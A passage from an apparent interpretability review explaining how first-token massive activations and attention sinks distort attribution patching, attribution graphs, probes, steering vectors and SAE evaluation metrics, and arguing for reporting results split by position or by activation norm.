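The error at position 0 could still be very large for certain model components. Suppose c, the contribution that gave the first token its large component, has length 3,000, and later layers have cancelled it to leave a final vector of length 100. Before multiplication by W_U, the estimate has length 30√d. The true effect is the difference between two vectors of length √d, so its length is at most 2√d, and the estimate is at least 15 times too large. But this applies only to the prediction at position 0, and in GPT-2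 small the main contributor seems to be an MLP, which a test of attention heads leaves out.

### Attribution patching

*Activation patching* tests what a component does by copying an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a wrong answer, replaces one activation with its value from a "clean" prompt, and measures how far the answer recovers. Testing every activation this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching approximates all of them at once with a gradient:

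estimated change = ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Here f measures the model's answer and a is the activation. Researchers had blamed normalisation for much of this method's error. Normalisation discards a vector's length, so its gradient is zero for any change along the vector.

Removing LayerNorm didn't make the linear approximation more accurate. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts that mention two people and require the model to name the right one. For every layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and compared the totals for the model without LayerNorm and the fine-tuned control. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear steps.

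The test is unlikely to provide much information about the first position, because prompts of this kind often start with the same word, such as "When". Later words can't affect position 0, so two prompts with the same first word have identical activations there. Patching one into the other changes nothing, and the gradient estimate is also exactly zero.

The error would probably be large if a researcher used the gradient to predict how setting the first token's vector to zero affects later tokens. In the middle layers, this is a change along the vector itself, so the gradient predicts almost no effect on attention. Yet Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations alone ruined LLaMA2-13B's predictions. A gradient can describe small changes to the first token's content while missing how much the model depends on the token as a whole.

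Summing over positions, as Baroni and colleagues did, can also hide which positions a component matters at. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends attribution patching to distinguish between positions.

### Attribution graphs

Some circuit methods freeze attention as well as normalisation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw *attribution graphs*, which show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can help reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers.

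To make the connections linear, they fix all attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. They also add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in as separate nodes in the graph. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

This design avoids two of the problems described so far. Each position keeps its own divisor, so the first token's normalised vector has the right length. The graph also includes whatever the reconstruction misses, so a bad reconstruction at position 0 can't spoil later predictions, as it can when someone splices an SAE into the model. However, the missing part appears as an error node, which has no inputs and no interpretation.

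Freezing attention causes a different omission. In the example head, the first token receives 86.5 per cent of the attention, but its value has a length of only 0.04, so it adds a vector of length 0.035 to the head's output. A graph would show this tiny contribution but not the first token's main effect, which is to keep the head from attending to other tokens, because that effect is already part of the fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, their graphs track the information that attention moves but not why the model moved it.

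Ameisen and colleagues tested the frozen model by changing activations at single positions and comparing the effects with those of the same changes in the original model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over further layers, with larger errors in the sizes of the effects than in their directions. They suspect that the missing divisors are the cause. This fits the table above, where an ordinary token's vector comes out 41 per cent too long after a change as large as the vector itself, while the first token's barely changes. They report these results as averages, so it isn't known whether the frozen model is more accurate at the first position.

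The running text of *Circuit Tracing* describes no special treatment of the first position. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the same method, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) don't explain how the library handles this position when it calculates a graph. They mention the position only in an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where they made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English by reversing and doubling the activations of features for Spanish at every position except BOS. The package's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, doesn't explain the calculation either. A graph for the same model on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a website that runs the method, lists BOS as the first token but doesn't show how the calculation treats it.

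For Gemma-2-2B, the library offers transcoders from Gemma Scope, whose developers left BOS out when training their SAEs. If they did the same for the transcoders, any features active at BOS would be unreliable, and much of the MLP output there would end up in error nodes.

### Components for the first few tokens

Researchers can also leave normalisation alone and simplify the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with a four-layer model of 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

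W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Part c measures the input's component along v_c and writes the result along u_c. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each position, from 0 to 1. Training rewards decompositions in which few parts are necessary at a time and the model's output changes little when the unnecessary parts are weakened in any combination, including combinations chosen to change it as much as possible. The model keeps its original normalisation throughout.

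About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. In the second layer's attention, three of the 48 key parts tended to be necessary only on the first few tokens of a text. Two of the 15 query parts tended to activate on the tokens immediately after the first. The automatic labels for these two query parts did not include this pattern, presumably because the labelling method focused on the tokens' meaning.

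The key parts might help give the first token the distinctive key that an attention sink needs. But "the first few tokens" is a wider range than position 0, and knowing where the parts matter doesn't establish what they do. This could be tested by removing the three key parts and measuring attention to position 0. The training method also encourages such specialised parts, because a part that is necessary on three of 512 tokens adds less than 1 per cent as much to the sparsity penalty as one that is necessary on all of them.

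The main accuracy figures are averages over positions. The original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 for the model rebuilt from all the parts. Weakening the unnecessary parts at random raised the loss to 2.84. In texts of 512 tokens, the increase of 0.01 could in principle come entirely from position 0, if the prediction there worsened by about 5 nats. For the increase of 0.13, that prediction would have to worsen by about 67 nats, far more than is plausible for a single token. Most of the damage must therefore fall on later predictions, though some of it could still start at the first position and reach them through attention.

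## Probes and steering vectors

Many probes and steering vectors come from the same simple calculation. A researcher collects activations from two sets of texts, one with a certain property and one without it, and subtracts one mean from the other:

v = mean(x, property present) − mean(x, property absent)

A probe can use v as its weights, and a steering vector is v scaled to a chosen strength. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the direction of v depends on the two groups, how the researcher normalises the activations and which positions they come from. If position 0 is included, its large component can end up in v.

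### Text length can contaminate a mean difference

If every text starts with a BOS token and all texts are equally long, the BOS vector contributes the same amount to both means, and the subtraction removes it.

This cancellation fails when the two sets of texts differ in length. If a researcher averages over all tokens, a component of 3,000 at position 0 adds 300 to the mean of a 10-token text and 150 to the mean of a 20-token text. If the texts with the property have 10 tokens and the others have 20, v contains a part of magnitude 150 that reflects only text length. If the difference in content has magnitude 20 and is at right angles to that part, the cosine between v and the direction the researcher wanted is 20 / √(150² + 20²) = 0.13.

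Researchers often create one set by putting an instruction before each prompt in the other, so the two sets differ in length. An 8-token instruction before a 20-token prompt lowers the first token's contribution from 150 to 107, a gap of 43. The gap is much smaller for long texts, at only 0.7 for lengths of 200 and 210 tokens. Subtracting one overall mean from every activation beforehand doesn't change the gap, because that mean cancels out in the difference.

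Even when the texts are equally long, high-norm tokens that occur later in them can separate the two sets' mean activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these tokens lie about 15,000 from the others along PC1. If each 100-token text contains two of them in one set and one in the other, the gap between the means is again 150, more than twice the norm of an ordinary token's content.

These figures are calculations, but measured mean activations also point largely along the large component. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found an absolute cosine of 0.949 between PC1 and the mean activation over all tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a similar finding, that the mean activation of models with the Qwen3 architecture is concentrated in the massive coordinates.

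Reading a single late token avoids the problem unless that token has a high norm. Most earlier methods read the last or second-to-last token of the prompt, according to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026). Methods that average over tokens can leave out the high-norm ones or remove PC1 from v.

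### What a probe can learn at the first position

Because of the causal mask, the activation at position 0 depends only on the token there. If that token is always BOS, a probe gives the same answer for every text, and its accuracy can't exceed the share of the more common class. If it is an ordinary word, the probe's accuracy depends on how informative that word is for the task. For example, "Le" is good evidence that a text is in French, but "The" is almost no evidence of whether a review is favourable.

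This limit doesn't apply to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and let each position attend to later ones. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) therefore considers extracting a steering direction from tokens before the user's prompt as well as after it.

A probe trained on every position of an ordinary model has to deal with the BOS vector, which appears equally often with every text of either class. The best it can do there is to output the overall frequency p of the property, which requires

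w · x_0 + b = log(p / (1 − p))

Since x_0 is so long, a tiny weight along it is enough to satisfy this equation. Training can therefore make the probe nearly insensitive to the large component. The direction of a mean difference, however, is not adjusted after the subtraction.

Evidence from trained probes supports this reasoning. Delisle and Tan trained logistic regressions to classify texts by sentiment, news topic or emotion, using activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. Across eight models, accuracy averaged over four datasets was between 79 and 86 per cent, and removing PC1 changed it by at most 0.17 percentage points. Accuracy with PC1 alone was 38 to 40 per cent, compared with roughly 35 per cent for guessing. Even this small advantage may come from text length, since averaging gives the first token more weight in shorter texts.

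The choice of tokens mattered much more. Probes on 20 SAE features were 8 to 18 points more accurate when they used the average over tokens than when they used only the final token. PC1 bypass hardly affected the probes that used the average. For probes that used the final token, it raised accuracy from 55.9 to 61.8 per cent in Pythia-160M and from 67.7 to 69.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but changed it by less than 0.6 points in the other six models. Both of these models have high-norm tokens after position 0, but so do larger Pythia models whose accuracy barely changed.

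The results differ for probes of properties that set the first token apart. Delisle and Tan also used linear regression to predict the model's loss at each token and the logarithm of the token's position. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the regression explained on new texts.

| Model | Loss: full activation | Loss: without PC1 | Position: full activation | Position: without PC1 |
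|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.258 | 0.241 | 0.988 | 0.826 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.959 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.192 | 0.949 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.370 | 0.200 | 0.967 | 0.675 |

In Llama, removing PC1 eliminates about two thirds of the regression's apparent success at predicting the loss. This fits the earlier observation that PC1 marks the BOS token, where the next word is hard to guess. The original score of 0.551 therefore greatly overstates how well activations reveal uncertainty in the middle of a text. Removing PC1 hardly changes the loss regressions in Pythia and Qwen, which have no BOS token and where PC1 also marks later tokens.

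### Outlier dimensions and cosine similarity

Researchers often compare activations, probes and steering vectors by cosine similarity, which a few coordinates can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this by splitting the cosine of two vectors into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In the last layer of GPT-2, the cosine similarity between tokens averaged 0.885 over 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia, so almost any two tokens looked alike. Three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97 per cent of that average. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate supplied 99.6 per cent.

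A coordinate with the same large value everywhere would raise all similarities equally without changing their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant coordinates and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. When they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained only 23 per cent of the variation in the old ones. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities explained 5 per cent.

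These outlier dimensions have large values at many tokens, so excluding the first position would not solve the problem. In texts of 128 tokens, only about 1.6 per cent of random pairs include a first token, far too few to produce an average similarity of 0.885. Timkey and van Schijndel instead subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

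Standardising also shrinks a massive activation. If a coordinate is 3,000 at one token in 128 and close to zero at the others, its standardised value at that token is √127, or about 11. That is still high, but a standardised vector with 768 coordinates has a typical length of 28, so the coordinate no longer dominates the vector.

They also zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers and measured how the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most. This result doesn't carry over to massive activations in the middle layers, where zeroing a few values ruined LLaMA2-13B.

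High cosine similarity between training pairs' activation differences can also make a contaminated steering vector look trustworthy. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean differences on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering worked more reliably when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. But suppose each difference contains the same text-length artefact, with norm 150, and an unrelated content part with norm 50. The cosine between any two differences is then about 22,500 / 25,000 = 0.9, although the differences share nothing except the effect of text length. High similarity is good evidence only after the researcher has ruled out such an artefact.

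Sometimes the dominance of one direction is useful. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that in a speech-recognition system built on Llama, later sink tokens had a high cosine similarity with the BOS token, while other tokens did not. Comparing each token with BOS could therefore reveal high-norm tokens that a rule based on position would miss.

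### What steering does to a long vector

The effect of a steering vector depends on the length of the activation it is added to. The figures in the next few paragraphs are derived from the formulas in earlier sections, not measured. A steering vector of length 50, added at right angles to an ordinary activation of length 100, turns that activation by 27 degrees and makes up 45 per cent of the length of the normalised result. Added at right angles to a first-token activation of length 3,000, the same steering vector turns it by one degree and makes up 1.7 per cent of that length.

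Steering the first position after the amplifying layer therefore has very little effect on later tokens. In the example head from earlier, the first token receives 86.5 per cent of the attention, but if the researcher steers every position, it supplies only about a fifth of the steering signal that reaches this head. The added vector keeps its full length until the late layers cancel the large component, but by then it can affect only the prediction at position 0, which text generation doesn't use when the prompt already contains the second token.

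Before the amplifying layer, the first token's vector has an ordinary length, and the same addition turns it by 27 degrees. The effect of this turn depends on how it changes the cosine between the MLP's input and s, the trigger direction that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified, because the MLP's output grows with the square of that cosine. For example, the first token's vector might have a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.5 with s, and normally acquire a component of 3,000.

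- A steering vector at right angles to both s and the first token's vector reduces the large component to 2,400, which still dominates the normalised vector.
- A steering vector along s raises it to about 6,900.
- A steering vector directly against s removes it.

Steering along s can also turn ordinary tokens into high-norm ones. A token with a cosine of 0.05 would normally acquire a component of 30, but adding 50 along s raises this to about 2,800. Steering every position in that direction could do this to the whole text. A direction for sentiment or style is unlikely to lie so close to s, but the possibility is a reason to check its cosine with s before steering in the first few layers.

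Two experiments support parts of this explanation. In the speech-recognition study, rotating an ordinary token's vector towards the BOS vector gave the token massive activations and made it an attention sink. Rotating two existing sink tokens towards ordinary neighbours removed both effects. Mao and colleagues found that the strongly negative values that weakened LLaMA-3.2-1B's attention sink also removed its massive activations.

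Raising the strength of a contaminated steering vector mostly adds more of the artefact. If the mean difference from the first example is scaled to length 50, its component in the intended direction has a length of only 6.6. Nearly all the rest pushes ordinary tokens towards or away from the first token's direction.

### Which token to read

Davarmanesh and colleagues showed how strongly the choice of token affects a steering vector. They built their training data from 400 short statements, half of them with a prefix such as an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage. They tried each of the last four tokens of every prompt in Llama-3.1-8B's chat format: a marker that opens the header naming the next speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The table gives the share of the benchmark's 512 concepts for which steering succeeded.

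| Type of concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| Love of a place | 77% | 7% | 20% | 23% | 78% |
| Personas | 46% | 25% | 63% | 33% | 63% |
| Experts | 36% | 14% | 55% | 34% | 79% |
| Moods | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 61% | 27% | 49% | 40% | 78% |

Four neighbouring tokens, none of them near the start, gave average success rates from 27 to 61 per cent, and no single token was best for every type. The method in the last column picks a token separately in each layer. It chooses the one with the highest total attention to the prefix in any training prompt:

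t = argmax_t max_p Σ_{j in prefix} α_tj

Here p runs over the prompts with the prefix, and α_tj is the attention from token t to prefix token j. The reasoning is that a token that attends strongly to the prefix probably encodes the concept. Two further changes raised the success rate to about 95 per cent: using the amount of attention as a training label, and steering only layers with significant attention to the prefix.

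An attention sink could distort this measure. If the sum included a BOS token, or if the first word of the prefix acted as the sink in a model without a BOS token, the score would mostly reflect how idle each token's heads were. Leaving the sink out of the sum would avoid this problem.

Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose activation vector differed most in length between prompts with and without the prefix, but this worked less well. They suspect that such differences can come from features unrelated to the concept, such as position.

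### Which tokens to steer

In the experiments above, Davarmanesh and colleagues select where to extract the vector, but then add it at every position. Other methods steer only the prompt, only the prompt's last token, or only the response. Steering only the response leaves the first position unchanged.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares these options using mean-difference vectors. It sets a separate maximum strength for each option because they become unstable at different strengths.

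| Tokens steered | Largest factor, Gemma | Largest factor, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All response tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The number of steered tokens can't fully explain the difference, since a response also contains many tokens. Something else about changing the whole prompt seems to make it more disruptive. Damage to the attention sink is one possible reason, but the comparison doesn't separate position 0 from the rest of the prompt. Repeating the comparison with only position 0 left unsteered would test this.

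*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the first few generated tokens, sometimes just one, often keeps much of the effect of steering throughout generation and does less harm to the model's general abilities. The paper explains this by comparing steering to prompting. If everything else stays fixed, changing one token's vector can produce the same output from an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. Later tokens can keep attending to the changed token, so its influence lasts. After the amplifying layer, position 0 would be a poor choice for that token, because by the earlier calculation the steering vector would have to be about 30 times as long as at other positions to turn the token's vector as far.

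*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an instruction in the prompt as a kind of steering and finds that it changes activations strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others. Adding the same steering vector at every position therefore imitates a prompt only crudely. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) varies which tokens receive the vector while keeping the direction, layer, strength per token and steering budget fixed, a design that could isolate the effect of position.

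### Steering with SAE features

An SAE offers another way to steer, by changing the values of a few features. The choice of features then matters as much as the choice of position. The agreement test introduced earlier shows this. It copies the values of five highly ranked features from one sentence into another to make the model switch between "is" and "are":

h' = h + λ Σ_j (z_j,donor − z_j) d_j

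Here z_j is the value of feature j, d_j is its direction and λ sets the strength, with λ = 1 copying the donor's values exactly. Delisle and Tan edited every position in the four models below.

The table compares the standard importance ranking with the two remedies described earlier, post-hoc selection and PC1 bypass.

| Model | Standard, λ = 1 | Post-hoc, λ = 1 | PC1 bypass, λ = 1 | Post-hoc, λ = 2 |
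|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 78.7% |

The higher rates reported earlier for the same task came from a version that edited the SAE's reconstruction. This version edits the original activation, so it keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

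Causal masking helps explain the zeros. As with attribution patching, the edit does nothing at position 0 if both sentences start with the same word. Features that matter mainly at the first token are then useless for changing the verb, even if removing them does a lot of damage.

Better feature selection helped much less in Qwen than in Pythia at λ = 1. Doubling the size of the edit raised Qwen's success rate to 47 per cent, so the selected features were relevant but the original edit was too weak. When features were chosen by the standard ranking, doubling the edit left the success rate at zero in GPT-2 and Pythia and at 0.5 per cent in Qwen. In Pythia-1.4B, editing one post-hoc feature worked almost as well as editing five, and the edit worked equally well with the matching features of an SAE from another training run.

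The gains don't extend to every task. When Delisle and Tan tried to change which of two people a sentence referred to, the post-hoc ranking raised success from 0.4 to 12.3 per cent in GPT-2, but no other model exceeded 3.3 per cent with any ranking.

### Traces of fine-tuning in the first few tokens

Early tokens can be highly informative when the question concerns the model instead of the text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five positions:

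δ_j = mean(h_j,fine-tuned − h_j,original)

This subtraction avoids the problem of text length because it compares the two models at the same position in the same text. The large component cancels to the extent that fine-tuning left it unchanged. If the text starts with a BOS token, the causal mask prevents δ_0 from depending on the text that follows, so δ_0 reflects only the change in the model's weights. Position 0 therefore allows a controlled comparison of two models, even though it is useless for classifying texts.

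Minder and colleagues read difference vectors with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt and records which words the model then predicts. At the best position for each model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the difference vector to every token during generation also made the fine-tuned model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

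They then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general objective in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the activation results identified it in only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

The traces also appear at positions after 0. Minder and colleagues looked at positions up to 128 and found that the most informative one varied between models, though later positions generally carried less information. The agent did about equally well with any of the first few positions, but its results varied more with later ones.

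Minder and colleagues set the steering strength by scaling δ to the average norm of the model's activations. They left the first three tokens out of that average because their norms are often unnaturally high. In a 10-token text, one activation with a norm of 3,000 among nine with norms of 100 would raise the average to 390 and make the steering vector almost four times too large.

Position 0 also gave misleading results for one model, which had learned false facts about a comment used in computer code. Patchscope returned many programming words at the model's BOS token. These words inflated the relevance scores, so Minder and colleagues left the model out of that comparison.

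The traces seem to come from overfitting to a single topic. When the fine-tuned model's activations along δ were replaced with the original model's, the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of three models, the same change improved predictions on unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the general topic.

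## Whether results should be reported per position

Minder and colleagues kept each of the first five positions separate. Most evaluations of SAEs average over all tokens, so their scores depend on how often high-norm tokens occur, and therefore on text length.

### The same SAE at different text lengths

Suppose the first token's vector has length 3,000, and all the others have length 100 and lie at right angles to it. An SAE rebuilds the first token perfectly and misses 20 per cent of the squared length of every other token. For a text of T tokens, and ignoring a small correction for the mean,

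FVU ≈ 0.2 · (T − 1) · 100² / (3,000² + (T − 1) · 100²) = 0.2 · (T − 1) / (T + 899)

| Text length | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 128 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 512 | 7.2% | 20% |
| 2,048 | 13.9% | 20% |

An SAE with half this error would score 6.9 per cent on texts of 2,048 tokens, so it would look almost three times worse than the first SAE does on texts of 128 tokens.

Delisle and Tan's measurements follow the same pattern. They scored a published SAE for Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, on about 100,000 tokens at each of three lengths.

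| Text length | Tokens scored | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | Without position 0 | 80.0% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | Without position 0 | 55.0% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| 2,049 | Without end-of-sequence tokens | 31.6% | 0.122 | 0.178 |

From the shortest texts to the longest, total FVU rises fivefold while content FVU falls by 8 per cent. If every text has the same number of high-norm tokens, the ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance should be inversely proportional to text length. Multiplying the ratio by the length gives roughly constant values of 905, 1,022 and 1,011, as expected. The match is a little surprising because the longest texts are several documents joined by end-of-sequence tokens.

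The actual length of the texts matters, not the token limit. When Delisle and Tan raised the limit for GPT-2 from 128 to 512 tokens, the average text grew only from 77 to 100 tokens, because most of their Wikipedia paragraphs are short. PC1's share fell only from 96.7 to 95.6 per cent.

Average splicing damage can fall as texts get longer, even when total FVU rises. Suppose an SAE adds 7 nats to the loss at position 0 and 0.05 nats at every other position. The average increase is 0.104 nats for texts of 128 tokens and 0.053 for texts of 2,048. The same SAE would then appear about half as harmful on the longer texts when judged by loss, but its total FVU would be nearly six times as high. Damage that spreads to later tokens through attention need not shrink in this way.

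### What an overall average can conceal

An average over all tokens can rank two SAEs in the wrong order. For layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope includes one SAE with 50 active features and another with 100. Delisle and Tan found that the SAE with 100 had a lower FVU on ordinary tokens (0.208 versus 0.240) but a higher FVU over all tokens (1.10 versus 1.02), because both SAEs fail on the high-norm tokens that their training left out, and the one with 100 fails worse. The overall average would therefore lead someone who splices only at ordinary tokens to choose the less accurate SAE for those tokens.

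Comparisons between projects can be even more misleading. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs have a total FVU of 0.0083, while a Llama Scope SAE with 128,000 features has 0.318, which looks 38 times worse. Most of the gap is there because the Llama Scope evaluation leaves out start tokens. The content FVU is 0.255 for Delisle and Tan's SAEs and 0.325 for the Llama Scope SAE, which uses only about half as many active features.

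Even within a single release that uses one exclusion rule, SAEs with similar total FVUs can have different content FVUs. Two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, one at layer 9 and one at layer 21, each have a total FVU of about 0.146, but their content FVUs are 0.152 and 0.227, respectively.

All three cases are evidence against reporting a single average of total FVU. They don't show that position is the right way to divide the tokens, since content FVU or a split by norm would also reveal the differences.

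### Gains from separating positions in circuits

Research on circuits offers more direct evidence that positions are worth separating. Automatic methods usually score each edge, a connection between two model components, by summing its importance over positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* identifies two problems with this: large positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel out, and an edge that matters greatly at one position can rank below an edge that matters slightly at many.

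The paper measured both problems in GPT-2 small on prompts where the model has to name the person who receives something. Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent, while repeating the ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9 per cent. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5 and 3.6 per cent.

Its own method scores each edge separately at each position, including attention edges that run from one position to another. Real prompts vary in length, so the tenth token may be a name in one and a verb in the next. The method therefore uses a *schema* to divide every prompt into the same labelled spans, such as "subject" or "first year", and adds up the scores within each span. A language model can write and apply the schemas. When it was also given information about which tokens most affected the studied model's answer,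 its schemas worked about as well as those written by people.

To evaluate a circuit, the researchers disabled all the edges outside it and checked how often the model still predicted the same final token. On a task about completing a range of years, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small were as faithful as ordinary circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the naming task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

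Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because an ordinary circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position. The result also has little to do with position 0. In the task about years, the paired prompts differ only in the starting year, so edges at position 0 get a score of zero with either method, as in the attribution patching test described earlier. The gains come from later positions and from grouping tokens by their role in the sentence instead of by position number.

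### Problems with position curves

The most detailed report would be a curve with one score for each position. Lieberum and colleagues plotted such curves for Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. In the middle layer, the reconstruction error started close to zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens. For SAEs on the residual stream, it then kept rising more slowly. For SAEs on attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens, and for those on MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

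The corresponding curves for splicing damage were too noisy to establish an effect of position, though damage seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens. Some noise is unavoidable because each text supplies only one token per position. With texts of 128 tokens, the sampling error at a single position can be about 11 times that of the average over all positions.

More data would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't help with high-norm tokens that turn up at different positions in different texts. Suppose each 128-token text in the first example has a second high-norm token, equally likely to be at any position after the first, and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly too. At any given later position, one text in 127 then has a vector of length 3,000. This adds about 9,000,000 / 127 ≈ 71,000 to the average squared length there, compared with 10,000 from ordinary tokens. The FVU at that position is

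0.2 × 10,000 / 81,000 ≈ 2.5%

The curve would therefore show an error of about 2.5 per cent at every position after the first, even though the error on ordinary tokens is 20 per cent, so separating the positions would not help.

Pythia and Qwen are close to this case, since PC1 still dominates their variance without position 0. In the Pythia-160M table, total FVU on the 128-token texts is still only a fifth of content FVU when position 0 is excluded. In other models, the additional high-norm tokens are full stops or line breaks, which can also occur almost anywhere.

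A per-position error curve also needs a clearly defined denominator, especially at position 0. In the earlier comparison of a first and an ordinary token, the first token's squared error was tiny relative to its whole vector but large relative to its content. Dividing by the variance among first tokens gives the larger figure, because the variance excludes the component they share. If position 0 always holds a BOS token, the activation there never varies, so the variance is zero and the ratio is undefined.

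### Splitting tokens by norm

Splitting tokens by norm separates out high-norm tokens wherever they occur. The table compares scores split this way with the usual scores for Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs. Ordinary tokens are those whose norm, measured from the mean activation, is less than ten times the median.

| Model | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, ordinary tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, ordinary tokens |
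|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.014 | 0.323 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 0.174 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Dropping the high-norm tokens raises total FVU a great deal, but in Qwen it is still 20 times lower than content FVU. It stays low because the high-norm tokens shift the overall mean away from the ordinary tokens, by about 43 in GPT-2 and 285 in Qwen, and this constant offset, described earlier, is easy to reconstruct. With content of length 65 in both models, the offset predicts total FVUs of 0.095 in GPT-2 and 0.014 in Qwen, almost exactly the measured values.

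The remedy is to recompute the mean after removing the high-norm tokens. Delisle and Tan did this for the Qwen-Scope SAEs, and total FVU and content FVU were then within 3 per cent of each other at layers 7 and 18.

Content FVU requires no cutoff, but it can miss failures at the first position. In GPT-2, high-norm tokens account for only 0.6 per cent of the squared error outside PC1. Doubling their squared error would raise content FVU from 0.137 to 0.138, but could noticeably worsen the prediction of the second token. Content FVU also excludes errors along PC1, which affect the loss in some models.

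Reporting the first position separately is the simplest option, and it works for GPT-2 and for Llama with a BOS token. Splitting by norm works for these models and also for Pythia and Qwen, so it is the better default. The norm cutoff becomes somewhat arbitrary near the output, where the long vectors shrink, but the split matters less there because PC1 usually holds less of the variance.

### Late positions and features that track position

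Neither split would show a gradual change along the text. If an SAE misses 15 per cent of the content up to position 127 and 60 per cent from position 128 to 255, the average for ordinary tokens is about 37 per cent, which is far from the figure for either half. SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on short texts do break down on longer ones.

Some features also follow position itself, such as the two that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small alongside the first-position feature. The model's learned position vectors form a helix with about two turns over 1,024 positions, and average feature activations rise and fall with it. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removes this pattern. Averaging over all positions after the first would smooth it out. Removing PC1 would leave most of it, since the rest of the activation still predicts position well.

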